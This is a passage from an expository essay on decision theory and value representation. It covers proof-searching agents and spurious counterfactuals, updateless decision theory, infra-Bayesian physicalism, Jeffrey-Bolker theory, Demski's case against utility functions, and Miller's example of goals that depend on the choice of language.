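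We have just worked out that the agent takes action 1, but the agent can't reproduce our argument before it decides. The argument assumes that the axioms are consistent, and Gödel showed that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. This limitation helps the agent, because if it could prove early on that it won't take action 2, it could also prove that action 2 leads to any sum at all, and the method would fail.

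A long enough calculation refutes "I take both boxes and get $1,000", so it is not a complete theory in the strict sense. It works as a possibility only because the agent stops searching before it finds the refutation. This agent's possibilities therefore depend on how much it can prove as well as on its language.

### Ambient control

The world program has no inputs, so nothing in it is marked as the part the agent controls. In *Controlling Constant Programs*, Nesov (2010) argues against marking any such part. Suppose the predictor runs a second program that has different code from the agent's but always gives the same answer. If the problem statement treats only the agent's own call as controllable, the prediction looks fixed and taking both boxes looks best. If the agent instead proves that the two programs give the same answer, it can derive the same two "if" sentences as before and take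 the million.

Nesov calls this "ambient control". The agent affects the outcome through anything, anywhere, whose properties follow from facts about its decision, and part of its job is to find those things. We only need to define the utility of the actual world, without listing the worlds the agent could bring about or assigning a utility to each, because the agent derives the alternatives through its proofs.

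Nesov later replaced the two programs with axioms. The symbols A and U stand for the agent's actual action and the actual utility, and any axioms that define them can be used. The agent looks for proofs of sentences such as "if A = 1, then U = 1,000,000". Together these sentences give a utility function over actions, and Nesov shows that there is only one. If two such functions disagreed about an action, the agent could prove that taking the action leads to a contradiction.

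Nesov uses the word "preference" for the definition of U, not for its value. In Newcomb's problem, U turns out to be 1,000,000. If we had instead defined U as 1,000,000, its value would be the same, but the agent could prove that every action leads to 1,000,000, and it would have no reason to take one box.

Even provably equivalent definitions of an agent's preference can lead to different behavior. A commenter on Slepnev's post points out that an agent with limited resources may be able to prove things about one program that it can't prove about another, even if both always give the same result. Suppose proving two definitions of U equivalent takes a million steps and the agent stops after a thousand. It might find the best action under one definition and miss it under the other.

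### When a false "if" misleads the agent

The argument that false "if" sentences do no harm assumes that the agent also finds the correct ones. An agent that stops searching early or trusts someone else's proofs has less protection. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012) describes an agent that receives a proof as input. (UDT is updateless decision theory, the family these agents belong to.) If the proof is valid and shows that some action is best, the agent takes that action. Otherwise it works on the problem on its own. A malicious proof searcher can give the agent a valid proof that makes it choose badly.

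For example, suppose action 1 pays $10 and action 2 pays $5. The searcher looks for a proof that if the agent takes action 1, it gets $0, and if it takes action 2, it gets $5. If the searcher finds one, the agent will take action 2. The statement about action 1 will then be true because its condition is false, so a proof of the whole claim would make the claim true. A theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 shows that if the axioms can prove "if there is a proof of this claim, the claim is true", they can prove the claim itself. So the misleading proof exists, and the agent gets $5.

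The essay credits Benja Fallenstein with noticing the problem. Benson-Tilsen (2014) calls it "spurious counterfactuals" and proves results about agents that search for proofs and know too much about themselves.

Using probabilities instead of proofs doesn't remove the difficulty. In an example from the discussion of Slepnev's post, action 1 yields 1,000 and action 2 yields 5. An agent assigns 99% probability to "if I take action 1, I get 1" and to "if I take action 2, I get 5", so it takes action 2 and gets 5. Both sentences turn out to be true, the first because its condition is false, so the agent's beliefs would score high on accuracy.

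One reply is to add the "chicken rule", which says that if the agent ever proves it won't take some action, it immediately takes that action. As long as the agent's axioms are sound, no such proof can exist, because the agent would make the proof's conclusion false. This prevents the simplest way of getting a misleading "if".

Another reply is that the right consequences might have shorter proofs than the misleading ones, so the agent could use proof length to tell them apart. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* attributes a similar conjecture to Scott Garrabrant and argues against it. In its example, action 2 yields 5, and action 1 yields 10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it isn't. The agent takes action 1 if Peano arithmetic proves that action 1 yields 10, and otherwise takes action 2.

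Working inside Peano arithmetic, suppose the agent takes action 1.

1. There must then be a proof that action 1 pays 10.
2. Arithmetic can check that proof, so it can also prove that the agent takes action 1.
3. Putting these together, it can prove that the payoff is 10, and therefore that Peano arithmetic is consistent.
4. By Gödel's result, a system that proves its own consistency is inconsistent, so the payoff is 0.

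This is a short proof that action 1 yields 0, so the agent takes action 2 and gets 5. But Peano arithmetic is consistent, so a program that simply returned action 1 would get 10 in the same world. The chicken rule doesn't help, because Peano arithmetic can't prove that the agent avoids action 1, so the rule never applies.

Slepnev's method therefore works in simple worlds where the agent's search covers the straightforward proofs, but it doesn't give a general account of what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Slepnev also notes that the method explains what "could" means only when an agent reasons about itself. If the agent reasons about another agent this way, it can't make a false condition true through its own action, so it can draw absurd conclusions. He concedes that the algorithm is impractical.

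### Preferences over how programs run

Slepnev's agent cares about the output of one program. Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, had already proposed agents that can care about everything that happens while any number of programs run. If the physical universe is a program, or a program could describe it, then preferences about the universe are preferences about how that program runs.

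The agent starts with a list of programs, P₁, P₂ and so on. A possibility is a list of execution histories, E₁, E₂ and so on, each recording how the corresponding program runs. The utility function assigns a number to each such list. For each output it could give, the agent assigns probabilities to these lists and calculates the expected utility. It then gives the output with the highest expected utility. Dai leaves the source of the probabilities open and calls it a "mathematical intuition subroutine".

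Dai illustrates the proposal with the counterfactual mugging problem. The agent starts with $100, and a predictor tosses a coin. On heads, the predictor asks for the $100. On tails, it gives the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. With a perfect predictor and utility equal to money, the agent's policies compare as follows.

| If asked after heads | Balance after heads | Balance after tails | Average |
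|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 |
| Refuse | $100 | $100 | $100 |

An agent that ignored the run with tails after seeing heads would refuse to pay. Dai's agent pays, because its utility function still covers that run. The predictor doesn't have to be perfect. Paying costs $50 on average, so it is worthwhile if it raises the probability of the $10,000 prize after tails by more than one percentage point.

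If an agent's preferences about one program don't depend on what happens in another, we can replace the utility function over lists with a separate utility function for each program, weighted by probabilities. A utility function over lists can also represent preferences that do depend on what happens in other programs. Suppose someone wants at least one of two universes to contain life and doesn't care whether both do. Life in the second universe is worth 1 if the first is empty and 0 if it isn't, so adding up a separate score for each universe can't represent this preference.

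Each program without inputs runs in only one way, so most lists of histories are mathematically impossible. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, states explicitly that the designer has to specify which histories each program might produce, as far as the algorithm or its writers know. As with proof search, the domain includes possibilities that more calculation would rule out.

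Dai also extends the idea from programs to all of mathematics. The cosmologist Max Tegmark has suggested that every mathematical structure exists physically. Dai argues that we can't rule this out, and that we may care about mathematical structures whether or not it is true. The utility function could then range over combinations of sentences in a formal set theory, so the possibilities would again be theories.

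Dai acknowledges that translating ordinary values into this form is an open problem. Two programs could simulate the same village, one updating it from north to south and the other from south to north. Their execution histories would differ at almost every step, although nobody in the village could tell. Someone who wants the village to have clean water would have to find the water in both histories and count it equally. Dai's domain includes every detail of how a program runs, so a carelessly stated value can depend on the choice of program, just as it can depend on the choice of words.

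### Which computations the universe carries out

In late 2021, Kosoy and Appel, in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, proposed a domain that leaves out much of this detail. An agent's utility depends on which computations the physical universe carries out and on their results. (They work with losses, which are utilities with the sign reversed.)

A computational universe assigns an output to every program on a list. Three programs that each output 0 or 1 give 8 computational universes, just as three yes-or-no sentences gave 8 theories. A computational universe doesn't have to be mathematically correct, so in one of them the program that multiplies 7 by 9 outputs 16. Even a program that runs forever gets an output. Kosoy explained in an interview with Filan (2022), *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, that this does no harm because the agent will never get evidence about that output.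 So nobody has to check which possibilities are consistent before listing them.

A hypothesis then links computational universes to physical ones. For example, it may link a program's output to the number on a screen. Because one hypothesis can describe the physical world as particles and another as fields, Kosoy and Appel don't define utility over physical states.

They considered requiring each hypothesis to include a translation from its physics into the terms of the agent's values, but objected that this would make some absurd hypotheses too simple. Once a hypothesis contains a rule for identifying paperclips, adding that a constant of physics doubles when all the paperclips are red makes it only slightly more complex. An agent that favors simple hypotheses would take this one far too seriously.

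Instead, they count a program as running if the physical world would look different depending on its output. Suppose a lamp is green with probability 0.8 if a program outputs 0 and with probability 0.3 if it outputs 1, and is otherwise red. The two distributions overlap by 0.3 on green and 0.2 on red, for a total of 0.5, so the probability that the universe isn't running the program is at most 0.5. If the distributions didn't overlap, the universe would certainly be running the program.

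A possibility in the final domain has two parts: the correct computational universe and the set of computational universes that the physical history leaves open. The set must include the correct one. If 7 × 9 = 63 in every member of the set, the physical universe has carried out that multiplication. If 7 × 9 is 16 in one member and 42 in another, nothing physical depends on the answer, so nobody has worked it out or even arranged 63 objects in a 7-by-9 grid. With 8 computational universes, there are 8 × 2⁷ = 1,024 possibilities, because each of the 7 incorrect ones may or may not be in the set.

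Infra-Bayesian agents represent uncertainty with a set of probability distributions rather than a single one, and they judge each option by its worst expected result across the set. The simple arrow picture doesn't directly apply to them, because the worst distribution may differ from one option to another.

In this domain, unlike with sequences of observations, a donor can prefer a real well to a perfect fraud, because the utility doesn't have to depend on what the donor sees. To state such a preference, someone has to find computations that correspond to the thing the agent wants. For an agent that wants diamonds, Kosoy and Appel suggest starting with a theory of physics that defines diamonds and a program that simulates the theory. A history with diamonds in it counts as real if the universe carries out the computations that simulate that history.

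### Whether computations are a neutral domain

In some respects, computations are more neutral than any of the other domains. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) points out that all agents of this kind have the same domain, even if their senses and available actions differ. So we can say what it means for two of them to have the same values. Kosoy and Appel also prove that a program whose output follows from the outputs of others makes no real difference, so redundant programs are as harmless as the word "party" in Nora's language.

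But language matters again when people have to say which computations they care about. Kosoy and Appel note that one could define diamonds by their large-scale properties or by their molecular structure. These definitions may pick out the same objects in our universe but different ones in another, and Kosoy and Appel see no single right choice between them. The framework lets an agent keep one definition while its theory of physics changes, but doesn't supply the definition.

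This domain also can't express some values. Two processes that carry out the same computations have the same value, whatever they are made of. Someone who prefers a real garden to a perfect simulation can express this only if the real garden involves some further computation. The number of copies can't matter either. Kosoy imagines an AI running on two servers in different rooms, then on two servers side by side, then on one computer that calculates every byte twice to catch errors. There is no clear point at which two copies become one, so Kosoy concludes that the number isn't well defined. A universe with 80 identical happy people is then worth the same as a universe with one of them. Many people would disagree, and they would need a different domain to express their values.

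Another doubt is whether there is an objective fact about which computations the universe carries out. In this framework, a calculation counts as carried out if a hypothesis includes its result, so which calculations count seems to depend on what the agent knows. Kosoy and Appel reply that the agent is part of the universe, so once it has learned the result, there is a physical record of it, and another agent who knows this should agree that the calculation was carried out. They present this as a possibility that needs a formal theory. The reply seems plausible for results that an agent has worked out or looked up, but less so for results that its designers built into its assumptions.

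### The monotonicity principle

In the original framework, an agent can be sure that the universe is running a given program but can never rule it out, because a closer look at the physical details might always reveal another computation. This limits which utility functions make sense. According to the monotonicity principle, if the outputs of all programs stay the same, running more of them can never make things worse.

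Suppose an agent cares about two experiences, a concert and a toothache. There are four possibilities: neither, the concert alone, the toothache alone, and both. The principle requires "neither" to be no better than any other possibility and "both" to be no worse. Only 2 of the 24 possible rankings without ties meet this requirement. Under either ranking, the toothache alone is better than neither experience, and having both is better than the concert alone.

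The same reasoning makes the destruction of everything the worst possible outcome, and means that creating a separate world full of misery can never do harm. For a selfish agent, death is the worst outcome, and only its best-off copy counts. Kosoy and Appel recognize that people seem to have coherent preferences that violate the principle. They offer four possible explanations, roughly in order of plausibility:

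- Humans may not be the kind of agent that the theory describes.
- Something may be wrong with the mathematics.
- An agent can never be certain that death is the end, so someone who seems to prefer death to a terrible life may be giving some probability to an afterlife.
- The principle may be correct, and we should accept its consequences.

The third explanation turns a difference in values into a difference in beliefs, so it would not work for someone who is convinced that death is final and still prefers it to torture. The second looks more promising, because the principle comes from a particular way of calculating which programs are running.

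*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* changes that calculation by assuming, roughly, that the universe runs no more programs than the hypothesis requires. An agent can then be confident that a program isn't running, and it can count a toothache as worse than no experience at all. A selfish agent with several copies can also care about copies other than the best-off one.

A drawback of this change is that becoming more certain about mathematics or physics can add possibilities, whereas in the original version it only eliminates them. Suppose there are two computational universes and a single physical state. An agent that knows nothing about which computational universe is correct concludes that physics has no connection with the answer, and therefore that the universe isn't running the program that distinguishes them. If the agent then becomes certain that the first one is correct, it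 concludes that the universe is running that program after all. If the program were someone's toothache, the agent would come to count the pain as real just by becoming certain of a mathematical fact.

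## Assigning value to propositions instead of worlds

In all of these domains, the agent assigns numbers to complete possibilities, and anything less specific gets its value by averaging over them. In Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965), the agent instead values propositions directly, such as "the friend comes", and these need not be made up of smallest possibilities. Bolker's *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability* (1967) presented the theorem identifying which preferences fit Jeffrey's theory.

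### The averaging rule

The agent has a probability P and a value V for every proposition it considers possible. If A and B can't both be true, the numbers must satisfy this rule:

V(A or B) = [P(A)V(A) + P(B)V(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)]

Before Nora phones, a visit without cake has probability 0.3 and value 1, and a visit with cake has probability 0.2 and value 3, so "The friend comes" has value (0.3 + 0.6) / 0.5 = 1.8. This average changed when the bakery extended its hours. Such changes are normal in Jeffrey's theory, because the value of any proposition can depend on the agent's beliefs.

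Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, illustrates this with one of Savage's examples of an outcome, a refreshing swim with friends. The swimmer might get cramp, and might then drown. Suppose drowning is worth −1,000, cramp without drowning is worth 0, and 1% of swimmers with cramp drown. Swimming with cramp is then worth −10. If a swim without cramp is worth 10 and the chance of cramp is 10%, the swim as a whole is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−10) = 8. Bolker's version of the theory assumes that every proposition can be divided like this into more specific ones, so none of them describes a single world.

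Jeffrey's agent, unlike Savage's, doesn't have to rank acts it considers impossible. It combines propositions only with "and", "or" and "not", and each proposition keeps the probability the agent actually gives it.

To fit the theory, a ranking of propositions must be complete, transitive and continuous in a technical sense, and it must satisfy two axioms. One of them, averaging, says that if A and B are incompatible, "A or B" must rank between them when one is better, and equal to them when they are equally good. This is much weaker than von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence condition, because the agent never has to mix prospects in arbitrary proportions.

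The other axiom, impartiality, concerns a test of whether two propositions are equally probable. Suppose A and B are each worth 1, and C is worth 0 and has probability 0.2. No two of them can be true together. If A has probability 0.2, "A or C" is worth 0.5. If B has probability 0.6, "B or C" is worth 0.75. An agent that prefers "B or C" shows that it finds B more probable than A, and an agent that is indifferent shows that it finds them equally probable. Impartiality requires that an agent that is indifferent with one such C be indifferent with every other. Broome concedes that this explanation relies on the formula that the axioms are supposed to justify, and finds the same fault in one of Savage's postulates.

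The value of a proposition is how welcome it would be to learn that it is true, which can conflict with good decision-making. Suppose two selfish twins who think alike each choose between acting nicely and acting nastily. If both are nice, each gets 5, and if both are nasty, each gets 1. If only one is nasty, that twin gets 7 and the other gets 0. If the twins make the same choice 90% of the time, the news "I act nicely" is worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and "I act nastily" is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 7 = 1.6. So "I act nicely" is better news, even though each twin gets more by acting nastily whatever the other does.

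Broome accepts this as a serious objection to Jeffrey's theory as a guide to action, but not to the theory as an account of what is better for someone. It would be better for a twin if it turned out that she acted nicely. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* adds that the framework doesn't require a particular rule for choosing, and a rule based on causes can use the same propositions.

### Regrouping the possibilities

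"Nora phones" is a proposition too, so the averaging rule also gives its value. We can divide it up in several ways:

- By world, it is worth 1.2, as before.
- By whether the friend comes, a visit has probability 0.6 and is worth (0.3 + 0.9) / 0.6 = 2, so the total is 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 2 = 1.2.
- By whether there is cake, "no cake" has probability 0.7 and is worth 0.3 / 0.7 = 3/7, so the total is 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 1.2.

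Multiplying both sides of the averaging rule by P(A) + P(B), the probability of "A or B", shows that the product of probability and value for "A or B" is the sum of the products for A and B. These products add just as probabilities do, so the answer never changes, because regrouping only changes the order of the addition.

The homeowner who needed a roofer went wrong by giving "job done" the same value whoever did the work. In Jeffrey's theory, "A does the job" and "B does the job" are different propositions, worth 9.2 and 6. The homeowner can therefore rank the builders correctly without distinguishing good work from bad, as long as these two values already reflect how often each builder works well.

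### One ranking, several directions

An agent's preferences between von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries determine its utilities, except for the choice of zero and unit. Preferences between propositions determine less. Suppose a football fan thinks the team is equally likely to win (A) or lose (B), and values a win at 1 and a loss at −1. A big win and a narrow win each have probability 0.25, and are worth 2 and 0 respectively. Nothing else matters to the fan. A second fan is more confident of a win but would take a loss harder.

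| Proposition | First fan: probability | First fan: value | Second fan: probability | Second fan: value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big win | 0.25 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Win (A) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 2/3 |
| Narrow win | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Big win or loss | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Any result | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Narrow win or loss | 0.75 | −2/3 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Loss (B) | 0.5 | −1 | 0.25 | −2 |

Both sets of numbers obey the averaging rule and give the same ranking, including the ties. But the fans' values have different directions. They are (2, 0, −1) and (1, 0, −2) for a big win, a narrow win and a loss, which are about 22 degrees apart by the measure of Durand and colleagues.

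Bolker proved exactly how far this freedom extends. Two pairs of probabilities and values represent the same preferences if and only if

V′ = (aV + b) / (cV + d) and P′ = P × (cV + d)

for some numbers a, b, c and d that meet three conditions:

- ad − bc is positive, which preserves the order.
- cV + d is positive for every proposition, which keeps the probabilities positive.
- cV + d equals 1 for the proposition that is always true, which gives that proposition a probability of 1.

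Setting a = 1, b = 0, c = 1/2 and d = 1 turns the first fan's numbers into the second fan's. If c is 0, then d is 1, which gives the familiar change of zero and unit and leaves the probabilities the same. Other values of c change the probabilities too, with changes in the values that preserve the ranking. The fans' ranking fits any probability of losing strictly between 0 and 0.75.

The impartiality test can't distinguish the two fans, because it compares only equally good propositions, and the transformation multiplies their probabilities by the same factor. Lotteries could distinguish them if both fans accepted the stated odds. The first fan would value a fair coin toss between a big win and a loss at 0.5 and choose it over a certain narrow win, while the second would value it at −0.5 and refuse it. Jeffrey's theory leaves out such gambles unless the agent thinks they could happen, so it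 has less evidence for determining the agent's probabilities and values.

*Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* mentions two ways to make the probabilities unique. One is to take some comparisons of probability as given, in addition to the preferences. In this example, the judgment that a win and a loss are equally likely is enough, because they differ in value. The other is for values to be unbounded above and below, since cV + d would then be negative somewhere unless c were 0. Broome notes that nobody has given an intuitive account of what makes an agent's preferences unbounded in this way, so it would be hard to check whether a real agent's preferences are.

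### Why beliefs and values are separate at all

We usually treat beliefs as right or wrong and values as up to each person. Dai (2009), in *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?*, asks what justifies this difference if we can split the same preferences into beliefs and values in many ways. Dai's example is Coherent Extrapolated Volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should work out what an ideal humanity would want, partly by correcting people's false beliefs while respecting their values.

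The effect of such a proposal depends on how we divide preferences into probabilities and values, as the football fans show. Suppose the first fan's probabilities are correct. That fan needs no correction and remains indifferent between a narrow win and "big win or loss". The second fan started with the same preferences, but if we give that fan the correct probabilities and keep the values (1, 0, −2), the value of "big win or loss" falls to (0.25 − 1) / 0.75 = −1, and the fan now prefers a narrow win.

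Dai credits Nesov with observing that a second set of probabilities could replace the utilities. Halving the first fan's values and adding 1 gives 2, 1 and 0.5 for a big win, a narrow win and a loss. Multiplying each by the outcome's original probability gives the new probabilities, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, which sum to 1. Ranking propositions by the ratio of their new probabilities to their old ones reproduces the fan's preferences. The new probabilities are also the second fan's beliefs, so the same numbers can express values in one description and beliefs in another.

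One tentative answer in the discussion of Dai's essay is that separate utilities save work. If the first fan learns that the team has won, the probabilities of a big and a narrow win both rise to 0.5, while the utilities of those outcomes stay the same. With two sets of probabilities, the fan would have to update both. Another suggestion is that evolution favored people who represented their differences in their values and started from similar beliefs, since they could then share conclusions without going through all the evidence. These answers explain why the usual division is convenient, but they don't show that the other divisions are mistaken.

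Commenters also disagreed about a dog that stops barking after being hurt for it. One said the dog now values barking less, and another said it still wants to avoid pain and has learned that barking leads to pain. The connections that trigger barking may instead have weakened, in which case the dog's brain may contain nothing that corresponds to the distinction between a change in values and a change in beliefs.

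*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* keeps both Jeffrey's rule and the separation. Its agents assign an intrinsic utility to each of their "concerns", which are combinations of the things they ultimately care about. The value of every other proposition follows from these utilities and the agent's beliefs. For the fans, the concerns would be the three results. This gives a definite direction if we can find the intrinsic utilities, but we can't find them from the fans' ranking alone.

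### The reductive utility view

Demski (2020), in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, uses Jeffrey's theory to argue against a view that Demski calls "reductive utility". The view makes three claims:

- The possibilities an agent has beliefs about are physical configurations of the universe.
- A utility function from these configurations to numbers represents the agent's preferences.
- A program could compute that function.

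Demski had met the view mainly in conversation and acknowledges the risk of attacking a straw man.

The argument from ontology concerns the first two claims. It starts from the familiar drawbacks of defining a utility function over a physical domain. Whatever the agent cares about has to be defined in terms of quarks, and better physics can make the domain obsolete, which causes an ontological crisis for the agent. A physical domain also rules out uncertainty about value once all the physical facts are known, unless the moral facts follow from the physical ones.

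Demski proposes starting with what the agent can think about. Chairs and quarks then have equal standing, because the agent infers both from what it perceives. Nora can value "the friend comes" at 1.8 without knowing which arrangements of particles are friends. Perhaps she could add another detail to any description, in which case there are no complete worlds for her to value. Demski finds it hard to believe that humans have a utility function over worlds, and much easier to believe that they have expectations about propositions.

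A commenter objected that this doesn't match how people decide, which is by imagining what might happen, estimating how likely it is and judging how good it would be. Demski replied that Savage's fully specified outcomes are a lot to imagine. Small worlds are easier to imagine, but people extend them when they prove inadequate and try to keep them consistent with each other. Jeffrey's averaging rule is one such consistency condition. It lets an agent re-estimate a proposition's value by dividing the proposition into parts, valuing each part and averaging.

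The argument applies less well to someone who accepts utility functions but not physical worlds. Any probability and utility function over worlds yields values for propositions that obey Jeffrey's rule. Conversely, Bolker points out in *An Existence Theorem for The Logic of Decision* that if the propositions are sets of points and their values come from a utility function on those points, the probabilities and values determine that function. Demski conceded in the discussion that the essay shows only that one particular package of claims has a plausible alternative.

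### A button that may never be pressed

The argument from computability is about the third claim. Demski imagines an agent that gets 10 for pressing a button on any day it likes and −10 if it never does. We can write each world as an endless string of digits, with a 1 on the day of the press and 0 on every other day. A utility function is computable if a program can read the string, calculate the utility to any accuracy we ask for, and stop. No program can do this for the button:

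1. Suppose a program could, and we ask for an answer within 1 of the true utility.
2. Given the string of all zeros, it must stop after reading some number of digits, say a thousand, and return a number between −11 and −9.
3. Now give it a string with a thousand zeros followed by a 1. It reads the same thousand digits and returns the same number.
4. The true utility of this second string is 10, so the program is wrong.

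Wyeth and Hutter's continuity condition excludes this utility function for the same reason. After any number of zeros, both 10 and −10 are still possible.

An agent that values propositions doesn't have to evaluate the whole string. In Demski's example, the agent starts with probability 1/2 that it will never press the button, 1/4 that it will press it on the first day, 1/8 on the second, 1/16 on the third and so on. Its situation is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−10) = 0. If the first day passes without a press, the remaining possibilities are a later press, which had probability 1/4, and no press at all, which had 1/2. The chance of a press is now 1/3, and the situation is worth −3.3. After two days the chance is 1/5 and the value is −6, and after three days the chance is 1/9 and the value is −7.8.

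These numbers are quick to calculate, and they obey the averaging rule. On the first morning, for example, 1/4 × 10 + 3/4 × (−10/3) = 0. The agent can also use them to decide what to do. "I press today" is worth 10 and "I don't press today" is worth −10/3, so it presses at once.

One commenter suggested the simpler solution of using only two worlds, "pressed at some point" and "never pressed", which makes the utility function trivial to compute. Demski answered that the agent perceives individual days, and two worlds are too few to describe what it sees. We could keep the days and put an extra digit at the front, which is 1 if the button is ever pressed. A program could then read the utility from the first digit. But this moves the difficulty from the utility function to its domain, because the new language also contains a string that starts with 1 and continues with zeros forever. That string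 describes no world, and no program can recognize it as impossible by reading finitely many digits.

Kosoy, reviewing the essay, doubted that we need such utility functions and gave an example in which valuing propositions doesn't help. Someone picks a computer program by tossing coins, and the button is pressed on day n if the program halts after exactly n steps. The probability of a press on any particular day is computable, because we can run all the programs that could halt by then. The probability that the button is ever pressed is the probability that a random program halts, known as Chaitin's constant, which no program can compute to arbitrary accuracy. The agent therefore can't compute the value of the situation, which is 20 times this constant minus 10.

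Elsewhere in the discussion, Demski said that the theory doesn't require the probability of "pressed on some day" to equal the infinite sum of the daily probabilities, since no agent could check infinitely many of them. The agent could then use a number that is easier to compute. But Broome's statement of Bolker's theorem assumes that the domain contains infinite disjunctions and that preferences are continuous, so this reply seems to need a weaker version of the theory.

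The reply also has a drawback. Suppose the daily probabilities add up to 0.6 and the agent assigns 0.9 to "pressed on some day". It then assigns a probability of 0.3 to the button being pressed but not on the first day, the second day or any other day it could name.

Demski accepts a similar consequence. The essay favors logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to sentences that an agent hasn't yet proved or refuted. The agent may revise its expectations freely, as long as nobody can too easily find bets that exploit those expectations for a guaranteed profit. If waiting has some benefit, such an agent could forever put off pressing the button while always believing that it will press it eventually. Demski regards this belief as coherent but thinks we might strongly object to a system that behaved this way, and leaves open how to give it feedback that would prevent the mistake.

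### The missing language

Kosoy agreed with Demski that ontology is a real problem, but thought that Jeffrey's theory only hints at a solution. A full solution would need a language for the propositions, a rule for updating their values after an observation, and a theorem about agents that follow the rule. Demski hoped that logical induction could provide these, but Kosoy didn't think the essay had shown that it could.

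Suppose Nora learns that twins take turns being her friend, and she thinks either twin is equally likely to come. If she keeps the value of 1.8 for "the friend comes", the averaging rule requires the values of the two visits to average 1.8. Both could be 1.8, or one could be 2.6 and the other 1. This gives her more guidance than a utility function with no entry for either twin, but the rule doesn't determine which values she should choose or whether she should keep the 1.8. She also couldn't state either twin's value until her language had a way to tell them apart.

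Kosoy also argued that we don't need to give up utility functions to solve the problem. Infra-Bayesian physicalism keeps them by defining utility over computations, though in its original form it requires the monotonicity principle. In the discussion, Kosoy described a simpler strategy of defining utility in whatever large-scale terms the agent cares about, such as people. When the agent learns about particles, it gets a more detailed model of how people behave, but its utility function doesn't change.

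Demski doubted that humans have one such set of terms. Someone might see the world partly as an economist and partly as a hippie, with different things to value in each view. Combining the two views takes philosophical work, and nobody has shown that it ever ends in a fixed list of things for a utility function to assign value to. People may also value beauty that nobody observes, and it is unclear what exactly they are valuing. Kosoy found the beauty example too ill-defined to count against utility functions, and asked for an example as clear as an agent that wants diamonds.

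Kosoy replied that a theory of ideal agents doesn't have to reconcile the economist and the hippie. Human preferences are only partly coherent, so we should describe them as changing over time and learn from observation how they change. On this account, a person has a utility function at each moment, and the theory of rational choice doesn't determine how one changes into the next. Demski wanted the theory to cover that process too, because a person still trying to combine the two pictures has preferences in the meantime.

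## Testing whether a stated goal survives a change of language

Demski and Kosoy were arguing about how to find the right terms for an agent's values. Often someone has already stated a goal, such as "cool rather than hot" or "change as little as possible", and we want to know whether it depends on the terms they happened to use. There is a simple test:

1. Work out how the goal ranks the worlds when we read it in its original language.
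2. Find another language that has different basic terms but describes exactly the same worlds.
3. Apply the same instruction using the new basic terms.
4. Compare the two rankings.

If the rankings differ, the words of the goal did not fully determine the original ranking, which also depended on the original language. A list of utilities for individual worlds always passes the test because a new language only renames the worlds, but goals about features, differences or distances can fail.

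### The weather in two languages

David Miller devised the standard example in the 1970s, during a debate about truthlikeness, or how close a theory comes to the truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on truthlikeness presents it using a language with three basic terms, "hot", "rainy" and "windy", whose opposites are "cool", "dry" and "calm". We call this the everyday language.

The other language, which we call the Minnesotan language, keeps "hot" but replaces "rainy" and "windy" with "Minnesotan" and "Arizonan". Weather is "Minnesotan" if it is both hot and rainy or neither, and "Arizonan" if it is both hot and windy or neither. The table counts how many basic terms switch between true and false when we move from hot, rainy, windy weather to each of the eight worlds.

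| World | Minnesotan? | Arizonan? | Steps in the everyday language | Steps in the Minnesotan language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot, rainy, windy | Yes | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| Hot, rainy, calm | Yes | No | 1 | 1 |
| Hot, dry, windy | No | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Hot, dry, calm | No | No | 2 | 2 |
| Cool, rainy, windy | No | No | 1 | 3 |
| Cool, rainy, calm | No | Yes | 2 | 2 |
| Cool, dry, windy | Yes | No | 2 | 2 |
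| Cool, dry, calm | Yes | Yes | 3 | 1 |

Cool, rainy, windy weather is one step away from hot, rainy, windy weather in the everyday language, because only "hot" changes. In the Minnesotan language it is three steps away, because the weather also stops being Minnesotan and Arizonan. Cool, dry, calm weather is three steps away in the everyday language but only one in the Minnesotan language.

Suppose the weather is hot, rainy and windy, and someone tells the operator of a weather machine to cool things down but otherwise change as little as possible. This instruction fails the test, because an operator who thinks in the everyday language will keep the rain and wind, while one who thinks in the Minnesotan language will stop both.

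Whether "Minnesotan" or "rainy" seems like an artificial compound depends on which language a person starts with. Someone who grew up with the Minnesotan language could define "rainy" as "hot if and only if Minnesotan", and "windy" as "hot if and only if Arizonan". These definitions have the same form as the everyday definitions of "Minnesotan" and "Arizonan", so any reason for preferring the everyday language has to come from outside logic.

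### Goals with all else equal

When people say they want rain, they rarely mean that any rainy world is better than any dry one. Doyle, Shoham and Wellman (1991) show in *A Logic of Relative Desire* that, on this reading, someone who wants both rain and wind could not care more about one than the other. Suppose every rainy world is at least as good as every dry one, and every windy world is at least as good as every calm one. A rainy, calm world is then at least as good as a dry, windy one because it has rain, and the reverse is also true because the dry world has wind. The two worlds are therefore equally good.

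Wellman and Doyle (1991), in *Preferential Semantics for Goals*, instead treat goals as preferences with all else equal. They use a "framing", which describes each outcome by a unique list of attributes. A feature is a goal in that framing if, whenever two outcomes differ in that feature and match in every other attribute, the outcome with the feature is at least as good. For yes-or-no attributes, choosing a framing amounts to choosing the basic terms of a language.

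Suppose Priya, who gardens and sails, gives utility 1 to rain, 1 to wind and 0.5 to cool weather. We test the goal "cool rather than hot" by making each hot world cool while holding the other basic terms fixed.

| Hot world | Cooled in the everyday language | Cooled in the Minnesotan language |
|---|---|---|
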